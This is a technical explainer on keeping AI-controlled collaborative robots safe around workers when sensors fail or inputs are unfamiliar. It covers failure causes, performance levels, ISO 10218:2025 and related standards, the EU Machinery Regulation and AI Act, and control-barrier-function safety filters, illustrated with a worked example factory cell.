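# Keeping AI-driven robots safe beside people when sensors mislead or the unexpected happens

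## Robots beside people and the ways their inputs can mislead them

Industrial robots are programmable machines with several joints that move parts and tools. For decades most of them worked behind fences, which protect people whatever the robot does. In a collaborative application, people share a workspace with the moving robot, so sensors, software and brakes have to protect them instead. "Collaborative" describes how a robot is used rather than a type of machine. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, counts an application as collaborative if the robot and operator are inside the same safeguarded space for even part of the robot's sequence.

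The International Federation of Robotics (2026) put the world's stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025. It also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped that year, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics. Many of these machines never come near a person, so a 2024 European survey cited by EU-OSHA gives a better hint of how common shared workspaces are. In that survey, 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots (robots built for work near people) at their workplace. Most cobots work in the same space as people but do not yet work with them on the same task.

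An arm on a fixed base can hurt only people within its reach, but the danger zone of a mobile robot, typically a wheeled vehicle that carries goods and sometimes an arm, moves with the robot. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that cutting the power brings a fixed arm or a wheeled robot to a harmless standstill but makes a walking humanoid fall over, possibly onto someone.

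### From sensor to motor

A camera, a laser or a joint encoder takes a measurement. A perception model, usually a neural network, turns the measurement into a description of the scene, such as the positions of a part and a hand. A learned policy, which is a model trained to produce movements, generates the next movement from that description and sometimes a spoken or written instruction. A controller converts the movement into motor commands. The scene changes, partly because the robot moved, and the sensors measure again. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the labels sense, understand, decide and act for the same path.

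In many recent robots, the middle of this path is a single network. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language-action models, which map images and an instruction directly to robot actions. One of them, OpenVLA, has 7 billion parameters. Such a model need not produce a list of detected objects, so an engineer may have no record of whether the robot registered the worker's hand.

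The length of the path also makes failures hard to diagnose. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a hypothetical gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may have been wrong for that cup, or the movement may have come too late. An observer would see the same failure in each case and could identify the cause only from the separate components' records.

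A conventional robot repeats a program in which an engineer has set the positions, the speeds and the conditions for each branch. The engineer can run the whole sequence slowly before anyone comes near. If a part is in the wrong place, the gripper may close on air, but it still closes at a position somebody chose. A learned policy contains no such instructions, because training adjusts its parameters until its output resembles the movements in its examples, which are often human demonstrations. The policy then computes each movement from the current images, so a slightly different image can lead to a movement that nobody specified or tested. Some models also choose at random from a range of likely actions, so the same image can produce different movements.

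The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that vision-language-action policies remain highly sensitive to slight changes in the shape, position and appearance of objects, in lighting and background, and in the phrasing of the instruction. The arm's reach, the strength of its motors and any speed limit enforced by a separate controller still restrict what the robot can do. A safety engineer can work with those limits but cannot know the exact trajectory in advance.

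### The example cell

An example is a factory workstation where an arm picks parts from a bin and hands them to a worker. The arm moves at up to 1.0 m/s and has to slow down or stop by the time the worker reaches for the part. A learned policy controls the arm using a depth camera, which records the colour and distance of each point in the image. A separate safety laser scanner covers the same area. It sweeps a beam through a flat plane a little above the floor and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits, normally the worker's legs. The scanner reports to a safety controller that can slow or stop the arm. Neither the scanner nor the safety controller uses the camera or the policy.

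At 1.0 m/s the arm covers 10 cm in a tenth of a second, so if the policy works from an image that old, the arm may already be 10 cm from where the image shows it.

### Four causes of dangerous behaviour

The obvious cause of misleading input is a broken component. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in the cameras, radars and lidars (laser range sensors) of driverless cars. One is a laser diode that loses power. The beam weakens, echoes from dark or distant surfaces become too faint to register, and part of the scene disappears from the data. The light source in the example cell's depth camera could fade in the same way.

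A reading can also be wrong when every part is working. Radar waves sometimes bounce off a second surface on their way back, and the radar then reports a "ghost", an object where there is none. Such a reading is implausible if it conflicts with physics, recent readings or another sensor. For example, the ghost may appear two metres away without having approached, while a camera shows bare floor there. In the cell, a polished steel part could scatter the depth camera's light and produce a false distance.

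An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained, though it may still be accurate. The standard case in Hodge and colleagues is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In their notation, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while the correct answer for any given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. A hand in dim light is still a hand, but the model was trained on few or no images of hands that look like that, so its output may be worthless. If the cell's owner adds a night shift, the policy faces this problem even though the camera works properly.

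Robots can also face events that their designers did not provide for, even when every sensor reports them correctly. For example, a second worker might reach across the arm's path to retrieve a dropped part. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *HRIBench*, using three learned policies on a simulated arm. The best policies succeeded in 53% of trials where a person gave the robot cues, and the best managed 50% where person and robot worked jointly. When a person intruded on the task, all three policies dropped to 10%. They kept to the prescribed order of steps throughout, but failed to give way, keep their distance or recover afterwards. Each task had only ten held-out runs. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the policies on examples of every task, including intrusions, so the policies might well do worse in an event that nobody had provided for.

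These causes overlap. Hodge and colleagues list a blurring camera among the sources of out-of-distribution data, so a hardware fault can produce an unfamiliar input. They also distinguish what the designers planned for from what the model learned. Rare European traffic signs fall within the intended use of a car built for Europe, but its model may not recognise one that appeared in only a few training images. A Chinese sign falls outside that intended use. An input the designers foresaw can therefore be unfamiliar to the model. They can also fail to foresee an input that resembles the training data, since the second worker reaching into the cell may look just like the people in the training images.

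That worker shows why handling one cause does not mean handling the others. Suppose the cell has a self-test for the camera's electronics, a comparison of the camera's distances with the scanner's, and a runtime monitor (a component that raises an alarm when it predicts failure) that compares each image with the training data. All three checks pass because the electronics work, the distances agree, and the image shows an ordinary arm in ordinary overalls, so the policy continues. A frozen camera that keeps sending its last good frame also passes the image monitor, because the outdated frame shows a familiar scene. The self-test or the distance comparison might catch this fault, at least once something in the scene has moved.

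The separate laser scanner has an advantage here because it slows or stops the arm when someone's legs are too close, whatever caused the bad movement. But it does not detect someone who stands outside the field and leans in above the scanning plane. Some dangers also have little to do with distance. Kim and colleagues give the example of handing someone a knife. A filter that enforces physical limits cannot infer that the handover is dangerous, while a model that can judge the situation cannot enforce limits in real time to prevent a collision. They conclude that no single mechanism covers all such failures. Their argument is about architecture and is not based on measurement, but nothing about the cell gives reason to doubt it.

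### Safety functions, missed detections and false alarms

A safety function is a function of the control system whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. EU-OSHA lists typical ones for shared workspaces, including stopping, limiting speed, keeping a minimum distance, and limiting force on contact. In the example cell, the scanner's stop is a safety function, but picking up parts is not, provided the designers have ensured that a bad pick cannot hurt anyone while the scanner's stop works. People quickly notice a policy that fumbles parts, but unless the system tests itself, a scanner that has stopped detecting people may go unnoticed until somebody steps into the field.

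Any device that detects danger can fail to report a real danger, which is a missed detection, or report one that does not exist, which is a false alarm. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. The number of false alarms is easy to underestimate because detectors make so many decisions. A monitor that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it is wrong about one harmless image in a thousand and every alarm stops the arm, the cell stops unnecessarily 36 times an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would prevent many of those stops, but it would delay the arm's reaction to a real danger by 0.2 seconds, in which the arm travels 20 cm at full speed.

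False alarms are a safety problem as well as a nuisance. EU-OSHA warns that they lead to anxiety, distraction and resistance to the technology, while too much trust makes workers less vigilant. People also have a motive to bypass a stop that interrupts work for no visible reason. A target such as "a robust detector" is therefore of little use to a developer. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate.

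### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Machine builders grade how dependable safety functions are on two scales, from two families of international standards. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023) defines the performance level (PL) as a measure of how well the safety-related parts of a control system can perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions". PL runs from a (lowest) to e (highest). The safety integrity level (SIL) runs from 1 to 4, but machinery uses only 1 to 3. Both scales depend partly on the average frequency of dangerous failures, which leave the safety function unable to do its job. The table combines the frequency bands from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* with the matching SILs from DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a handbook from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

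| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | at least 10⁻⁵, under 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | at least 3 × 10⁻⁶, under 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | at least 10⁻⁶, under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | at least 10⁻⁷, under 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | at least 10⁻⁸, under 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

PL d means at least one dangerous failure per ten million hours and fewer than one per million hours. For a single cell running day and night, one failure per million hours is one in about 114 years. A thousand such cells would have about one to nine dangerous failures a year. Not every failure would injure someone, because a person would also have to be in the way before anyone noticed the fault.

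The figure applies to the whole chain from detection to reaction, and the rates of the links add up. If the scanner, the safety controller and the circuit that stops the motors each had a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the sum would be 6 × 10⁻⁷, still within the band for PL d. At 4 × 10⁻⁷ each, the sum would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the function would drop to PL c even though each link on its own falls within the band for PL d. If the rate of any link is unknown, the sum cannot be calculated. Ding and colleagues had this problem with a humanoid. They could account for the light curtain and the controller that ordered the stop, but not for the robot's balancing software, so they could not assign a PL to the complete function.

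For a rating, the scales require sound design methods as well as a low failure rate. Statistics can describe random hardware failures. DGUV distinguishes these from systematic faults, which are in the system from the day of its design, and attributes a large proportion of systematic faults to software. A scanner with excellent electronics still fails to protect people if an engineer has set its protective field half a metre too short. The required design methods are suitable redundancy, self-tests that find faults, precautions against one cause disabling two channels at once, and disciplined software development. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that the PL standard has expressly required a plan for managing functional safety since its 2023 revision.

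A PL covers only part of what can go wrong in the cell. Functional safety in this sense deals with hazards from malfunctions of the control system, and a perception model that overlooks a hand may not be malfunctioning. Car engineers use one standard for malfunctions and another for equipment that works as built but not well enough. Possenti and colleagues assign the weak laser diode to the first and the radar ghost to the second. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a perception module that needs no special rating under the malfunction standard but can still create a hazard by failing to identify an object on the road, without any hardware fault. A PL d for the scanner's stop limits how often the scanner, its controller and the motor circuit may fail, but not how often the policy may send the arm towards the worker.

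## Finding out which standards and laws apply

A safety standard is a technical document in which experts agree how to make a kind of product safe. Nobody has to follow one unless a law, a contract or a regulator requires it. A law binds everyone within its scope, but it often sets only a goal, for example that a fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Builders use standards for the engineering needed to meet that goal. ZDNet Korea (2026) quoted Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, as saying that standards are not law, but that a company has to comply once its customers or a regulator require certification.

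A builder can find the relevant documents by answering five questions in order:

1. What kind of robot is it: a fixed arm, a vehicle, a service robot or a machine that has to balance?
2. Where will it work?
3. Who can be there while it moves?
4. What are its safety functions, and which sensors does each one use?
5. In which market will somebody sell it or put it into use, and on what date?

The target market is the last question because many countries adopt the same international standards, so most of the technical work is valid in all of them. Some legal duties also depend on the earlier answers. The European Union, for example, has a stricter approval procedure for certain safety functions that use machine learning, and a builder can tell whether it applies only after listing the robot's safety functions.

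### Industrial arms in a workplace

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has two parts. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot on its own. ISO treats the robot as an incomplete machine because an arm cannot do a job without a tool and a task. Part 2 covers the working installation, which is assembled by a company called an integrator.

Roberta Nelson Shea, who has chaired the ISO working group behind the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, explains the two central terms of Part 2 in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). A robot application consists of the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the intended use. A robot cell is an application plus the safeguards that protect people from it. These may be fences, scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions, so a cell need not have a fence. Part 2 applies to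 whoever does the integration, including factories that buy the equipment and put it together themselves. Nelson Shea warns that many such factories assume Part 2 is somebody else's responsibility.

Whether ISO 10218 applies depends on where the robot is used and who is around it. Part 1 covers industrial environments. It excludes medical and healthcare robots, consumer products, machines that lift or carry people, and service robots in places open to the public. It also excludes hazards that arise when children or adults who do not work there have access. An arm that hands parts to a trained worker is in scope, but an arm with identical hardware and software that hands coffee to customers in a station is not.

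### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

The 2025 edition replaced one from 2011, which contained little about people working next to a moving robot. Builders had to look for the details in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO has now added those requirements to the main standard. According to *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), an interview published by the German sensor maker SICK, they include limits on the force and pressure of a collision and procedures for measuring both. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard of its own eventually, so the text may move again.

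The new edition also sorts robots into Class I, for small, weak robots, and Class II, for the rest. The class determines how strict the robot's functional safety requirements are. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot among the main changes. The class describes only the arm, so a Class I robot can still be dangerous if it holds a sharp part. ISO leaves such hazards to Part 2 and the design of the application.

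The new edition of Part 1 makes safety functions explicit. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 in it, while the 2011 edition required just a few. Many were already implied in the older edition, at least to careful readers. SICK gives the emergency stop, speed monitoring and position limits as examples. Nelson Shea says every robot manufacturer has gaps to close, so an arm that met the 2011 edition does not automatically meet the new one.

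For builders, the largest change may be in how dependable each safety function must be. The old standard often demanded performance level d (PL d) regardless of the robot or task. Under the new Part 2, the builder sets the level for each function based on the risk in that application. Tables in the standard help the builder estimate how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is and whether a person could avoid it. A stop that protects a worker who reaches towards the arm every minute will usually need a higher level than a limit that matters only during a yearly inspection. This method avoids expense where the risk is low, but a builder who chooses a level below PL d has to document why.

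The last addition is cybersecurity, which ANSI describes as limited to matters that affect the robot's safety. In a cell that depends on software settings, someone who can reach the safety controller over the factory network could shrink a protective field without touching the scanner.

Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027, and said the United States and Canada were preparing to adopt the new edition as ANSI R15.06 and CSA Z434. SICK's engineer calls retrofitting existing cells the biggest challenge, because many older installations only partly meet the new requirements and owners who modify them have to treat the new edition as the state of the art.

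### Mobile, service and humanoid robots

Part 1 of ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards created by the movement of a driverless truck or mobile platform that carries a robot arm. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. A vehicle that carries an arm therefore needs both standards, and its builder also has to assess the hazards of combining the two machines, such as the arm swinging out while the vehicle turns.

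ISO 13482 covers service robots used among the public. Its 2014 edition deals with personal care robots, such as mobile robots that fetch things and machines that assist a person's movements or carry people. It fits some commercial robots poorly, so a builder of the coffee robot would probably have to combine it with an individual risk assessment. The builder could also borrow design principles from ISO 10218, which ANSI considers useful for other robots.

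No published ISO standard is specific to humanoids. ISO is writing ISO 25785-1 for "dynamically stable industrial mobile robots", meaning robots that can fall over if they lose power. Franklin said the industry could not agree on a definition of "humanoid" because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. The committee therefore chose loss of balance as the criterion, so the standard will also cover four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They plan to publish around May 2028, which Franklin called fast for a standard. The committee is trying to avoid overlap with ISO 3691-4 and ISO 13482.

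Until then, a humanoid's builder has to assemble a case from standards for other machines, with limited help from research. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, and few dealt with standards. Sárosi found that the use of key safety standards in this research lagged behind the technology.

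American authorities are at an even earlier stage. On 23 November 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, asked the public which research on humanoids at work should come first. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the notice contains eight questions. They cover the tasks humanoids could do, how their risks compare with those of other robots, their effects on workers' trust and workload, which hazards deserve most attention, and which tests would show how safe the robots are in realistic conditions. Comments are due by 22 February 2027 under docket number CDC-2026-1882 NIOSH-366. The notice proposes no rules, so it doesn't change what builders must do today, but it shows that NIOSH regards the choice of safety tests for humanoids as an open question.

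### Standards for safety functions and sensors

Once the builder has listed the safety functions, five documents matter most: ISO 13849-1, IEC 61508, IEC 61496-3, ISO 13855 and IEC TS 62998-1. The IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's counterpart for electrical equipment.

| The builder's question | Document |
|---|---|
| Does the whole safety function reach the required performance level? | ISO 13849-1 |
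| How should engineers develop programmable safety electronics, in any industry? | IEC 61508 |
| Does this laser scanner detect people as it should? | IEC 61496-3:2025 |
| How far from the danger must the safeguard be? | ISO 13855:2024 |
| What applies if no product standard fits the sensor? | IEC TS 62998-1 |

ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels, and IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety integrity levels. A cell builder mostly works with ISO 13849-1, or with IEC 62061, which applies safety integrity levels to machinery. The company that designs the safety controller is more likely to need IEC 61508. A 2026 draft of IEC 62998-1 says these general standards are not enough for a new kind of sensor, because they give too little guidance on preventing it from missing a person in certain environmental conditions.

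IEC 61496-3:2025 closes that gap for laser scanners and similar devices that emit near-infrared light and measure its reflection. It covers devices that monitor a plane or a volume, provided that the smallest object they can reliably detect is between 30 and 200 mm across. Tests include interfering light, background reflections and a nearby scanner of the same design. The standard does not cover outdoor use or "complex classification or differentiation" of what the device detects, so a scanner approved under it registers an object in its field without identifying whether the object is a person. For most stops this is an advantage, because the scanner cannot miss a person by misclassifying them.

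The scanner's standard does not specify how large the field should be. ISO 13855:2024, which replaced the 2010 edition, gives the method for placing safeguards according to how fast a body or arm approaches. Its walking and reaching speeds are based on long practical experience. They do not cover running, jumping or falling, so a builder who expects anyone to run towards the robot cannot simply use them. The standard applies only to people aged 14 and over.

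A sensor may also have no product standard that fits. This is usually the case for radar, ultrasound, combinations of different sensors, and cameras that distinguish people from boxes. For these, IEC (2019) published the technical specification IEC TS 62998-1, which covers sensors that detect people or classify them against other objects, and includes tests for indoor and outdoor conditions. IEC (2023) added guidance on sensor technologies and algorithms in Part 3.

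The 2026 draft would turn Part 1 into a full international standard. Voting closed on 1 May 2026, and a standards catalogue lists publication for September 2027. The draft adds requirements on security weaknesses and hazardous radiation, and rules for using simulation models in design and testing. It also has an annex on children's body sizes and a note that sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. The draft's cover page states that it should not be used for reference, so the 2019 specification is the one to cite until the new standard is published.

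### Standards on AI in safety functions

ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 are hard to apply to a trained network because nobody specifies the network's behaviour in advance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, addresses this problem. A technical report gives information rather than requirements, so a builder cannot claim that a product complies with it.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes by how far known methods can establish its safety. For Class I, the existing functional safety standards are sufficient. For Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. For Class III, engineers cannot identify such methods. The report also distinguishes between uses of AI. A network may make decisions inside a safety function, only help engineers to develop one, or sit outside every safety function but still affect how often one has to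 act. The learned policy in the example cell belongs to the last group, because each time it makes a bad movement towards the worker, the scanner's stop has to work.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the planned follow-up, intended to add requirements. ISO and the IEC were still drafting it in 2025, so a builder should check its current stage in ISO's catalogue before putting it into a contract. The existence of a standard does not by itself settle whether AI should perform a safety function at all.

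### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. Dealers may continue to sell machines that a manufacturer lawfully placed on the market before that date.

The regulation puts the main duties on the manufacturer, which includes a factory that builds a robot cell for its own use. The manufacturer must assess the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must first remove hazards by design where possible, then add protective measures, such as a stop, against those that remain. It may rely on warnings only for risks that neither step can remove.

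Several requirements bear directly on robots with learned policies:

- No operator and no learning process may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. The risk assessment fixes the limits of the safety functions.
- A machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
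- For such machines, software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and somebody has to keep the data for a year. For all machines, a log of safety software versions has to cover five years after each upload.
- The manufacturer has to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine has to record changes to its software.
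- Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is about to do in a way that operators understand.

Article 3 does not define "self-evolving". A policy that continues to learn in the factory clearly qualifies. A network whose parameters stay fixed after training is harder to classify, because its behaviour came from machine learning but does not evolve in use. The cautious course is to treat it as self-evolving too. Keeping the arm inside a defined space takes little work, because a position limit in the safety controller can enforce it without information about the policy's planned movements.

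The same phrase determines who has to approve the machine. Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machinery themselves, but Annex I of the regulation lists exceptions. Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. A notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task, must assess these. For a built-in system, the assessment covers only that system. Part B lists devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions, whatever technology they use. Their makers may assess them without a notified body only if they apply harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements.

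A person detector sold as a separate device falls under Part A if it is self-evolving and under Part B if it is not. Even under Part B, its maker needs a notified body as long as no harmonised standard covers detection by a neural network, so the uncertainty over fixed networks has limited effect. The uncertainty matters more for a detector that a robot maker builds into its own machine, because Part A names built-in systems and the Part B entry for person detectors does not.

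### Harmonised standards and the January gap

A harmonised standard formally links voluntary standards to European law. When the European Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it may presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer can choose another solution, but must then show that it meets those requirements.

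The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave this status to the European versions of both parts of ISO 10218:2025 and of ISO 13855:2024 on 7 September 2026. But it did so under the old directive, and it repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027. A builder whose cell goes into service after that date should look for references published under the new regulation instead of relying on the old list.

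A standard is still technically useful after it drops off the list of harmonised standards, but following it no longer gives the builder a presumption of conformity, so it is harder to show an inspector that the robot complies. In May, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards for the new regulation exist, and to also take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability. For an industrial arm, this still means using ISO 10218:2025.

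Changes to an existing cell can restart the process. The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new protective measures, such as a guard or protective device that requires changes to the existing safety control system. A new version of a learned policy could meet that definition if it moved the arm into areas where people had been safe. A version that only picks parts more reliably, within the same limits, should not count as a substantial modification.

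### How the AI Act now applies to machinery

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and originally applied to machinery alongside the machinery law, so a manufacturer could have faced two sets of technical requirements for one vision system. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so only a few of the Act's own provisions still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The most important is Article 6(1), which defines what counts as high-risk.

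The requirements are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the article that obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and serious-incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, a manufacturer may use harmonised standards for the AI Act to show conformity.

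EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by a French body for occupational risk insurance in Europe, concludes that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the machine. It adds that the practical effect depends on a text the Commission has yet to adopt. From January 2027 until the Commission adopts that text, the general requirements of the Machinery Regulation apply, including those on self-evolving behaviour.

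The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", on which the high-risk class depends. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exclude AI that serves only convenience, automation or better performance. However, the definition also includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety, which can include a policy that picks parts. A builder arguing that a policy is not a safety component therefore needs evidence that something else keeps its failures harmless. In its original wording, Article 6(1) also limited the high-risk class to cases in which product law requires an outside assessment, which most robot cells do not need.

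### Applying the order to the example cell

The robot in the example cell is a fixed industrial arm, so the builder starts with ISO 10218-1. The manufacturer should state the arm's class, the edition of the standard it meets and the safety functions it provides. An arm that meets the 2011 edition may lack a function the cell needs, and finding this out before buying is cheaper.

The cell stands inside a factory, so it falls within the scope of ISO 10218, and the laser scanner stays within the indoor limits of IEC 61496-3. Only adult employees work there, which satisfies the age limit in ISO 13855. The adults-only assumption would not hold during a school visit, but the builder can stop the arm or keep visitors behind a barrier.

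The safety functions include the stop triggered by the scanner, the slowdown before it, the emergency stop and a limit on the space the arm may enter. The builder uses Part 2 of ISO 10218 to determine the performance level each function requires, ISO 13849-1 to prove that the function reaches it, and ISO 13855 to size the scanner's field. If the arm is still moving when the worker takes the part, the limits on contact force also apply. The depth camera and the learned policy are not part of any of these functions, so the builder does not have to qualify either as safety equipment.

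That would change if the builder trained a network on the depth camera's images to detect a person leaning in above the scanner's plane. The camera would then be a safety-related sensor. IEC 61496-3 would not cover the classification, so the builder would have to turn to IEC TS 62998-1. The network might also bring the cell under Part A of the regulation's list and require a notified body. A light curtain, or a scanner that monitors a volume, would detect the same person, and established standards already cover both. For one workstation, using either of these would almost certainly be faster.

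If the cell is for a plant in Germany and starts work in March 2027, the Machinery Regulation applies. If the plant's own engineers build the cell, the plant is the manufacturer and can assess the cell itself. The makers of the scanner and safety controller will already have had to assess those as listed components. The plant's file should show that the scanner's stop and the position limit prevent injury if the policy commands a wrong movement. This also supports the case that the policy is not a safety component under the AI Act.

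In the United States the engineering would be nearly the same, with ANSI R15.06 in place of ISO 10218. CE marking and notified bodies would not apply. The employer would instead have a general duty under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards, and an employer who ignored the national robot standard would find it hard to defend the cell after an injury.

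## Deciding what people's safety may depend on

Early in a project, the builder has to decide which parts of the robot can be wrong without anyone getting hurt. In one design, a learned policy plans the work while a simpler layer, which engineers have verified separately, limits the robot's speed, force and working space. The builder then has to show that this layer keeps people safe whatever the policy commands. In the other design, a learned model is part of a safety function, such as a network that detects people in camera images and triggers the stop, so the builder has to show that the model itself is wrong rarely enough.

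### A verified layer around the learned policy

Automation World's *Why Industrial Operators Need Open Platform Ecosystems For AI-Driven Robotics* describes the typical division of labour in a factory. The AI interprets the task, the controller manages the motion, and the safety system governs when and how the robot may move. In the example cell, one cycle could run like this:

1. The policy proposes a movement, such as moving the gripper towards the worker at 1.0 m/s.
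2. The verified layer compares the proposal with its limits on position, speed and distance from people.
3. If the movement is within the limits, the layer passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it alters the command as little as it can, perhaps to 0.5 m/s in the same direction.
4. If no permitted command exists, or the policy stops responding, a fallback controller takes over. This is a simpler, predefined controller that brings the arm to a safe state. An alarm from a runtime monitor can trigger the same switch.

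Many industrial safety controllers compare the arm's measured speed and position with fixed limits and stop the arm if it exceeds one, without altering its commands. This is crude but easy to verify. A cell can also have a filter that smoothly corrects most bad commands, with the safety-rated stop behind it in case the filter fails.

Some limits are much easier for the separate safety layer to enforce than others, depending on what it has to measure. It can enforce a speed limit or keep the gripper inside a box-shaped region using only the encoders in the arm's joints, so a dirty camera lens makes no difference. To keep the robot at a distance from a person, the layer has to measure where the person is, which brings back the perception problem it was supposed to avoid.

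### Control barrier functions

Much recent research on the filter in step 3 uses control barrier functions. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes how researchers now add such filters to vision-language-action models to correct the robot's movements at run time, without retraining the model. *VLPSA* (2026) extends the idea to the robot's full body, since an elbow can hit someone even when the gripper is at a safe distance.

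A control barrier function, *h*, is zero or positive in every state that the designer counts as safe and negative in all others. With one distance constraint it can be as simple as

*h* = *d* − *d*_min

where *d* is the gap between arm and person and *d*_min is the smallest gap allowed. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The constant *α* determines how quickly the arm may use up the remaining margin. The arm may approach fast when *h* is large, but when *h* reaches zero, the right side is also zero, so the margin may not shrink further.

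If the person stands still, the gap shrinks at the arm's speed towards them, *v*, and the inequality becomes *v* ≤ *α*(*d* − *d*_min). If the person walks towards the arm at speed *w*, the limit drops to *α*(*d* − *d*_min) − *w*. The table uses *α* = 2 per second, with the minimum gap of 0.25 m and walking speed of 1.6 m/s that Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used for tests on an industrial arm in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*.

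| Gap | Margin *h* | Highest speed towards a person standing still | Highest speed towards a person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.75 m | 1.5 m/s | −0.1 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | −0.6 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | −1.1 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | −1.5 m/s |

The cell's arm moves at up to 1.0 m/s, so when a person is standing still, the filter does nothing until the gap falls to 0.75 m. At 0.50 m the policy may still command 1.0 m/s, but the filter limits the arm to 0.5 m/s. In general, the filter calculates the permitted command closest to the policy's, so it usually doesn't change sideways movement. A negative limit means the arm has to retreat. With a person approaching at a gap of 0.50 m, it would have to retreat at 1.1 m/s, faster than it can move. No permitted command exists, so the fallback controller has to take over.

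A filter can avoid states with no safe way out by checking for one in advance. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) does this with a backup controller whose behaviour is known. The filter simulates the backup controller taking over now, and allows only states from which that controller would bring the robot to a known safe region without leaving the safe set on the way.

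The simple *h* above also assumes the arm can change speed instantly. Parma and colleagues instead based *h* on the smallest gap that would occur if the arm began an emergency stop now. They assumed a reaction time of 0.15 s and braking at 2.5 m/s². From 1.0 m/s, the arm then travels 0.35 m before it stops, while a person walking toward it at a steady 1.6 m/s covers 0.88 m. For 0.25 m to remain, the gap must be at least 1.48 m when the stop begins. Unlike this calculation, their filter also uses the person's measured acceleration, so it can account for someone slowing down.

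Three robot arm controllers were compared in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds each, using the same recording of human movement. A conventional speed limit made the arm stop so often that it completed only 41 laps of its task. A plain barrier filter completed 994, but the arm reached 63% of its waypoints and swung into the operator's workspace while dodging. A filter that also limited how far the arm could leave its path completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the waypoints. A filter with a single distance constraint can therefore keep the arm away from one person but send it into something else.

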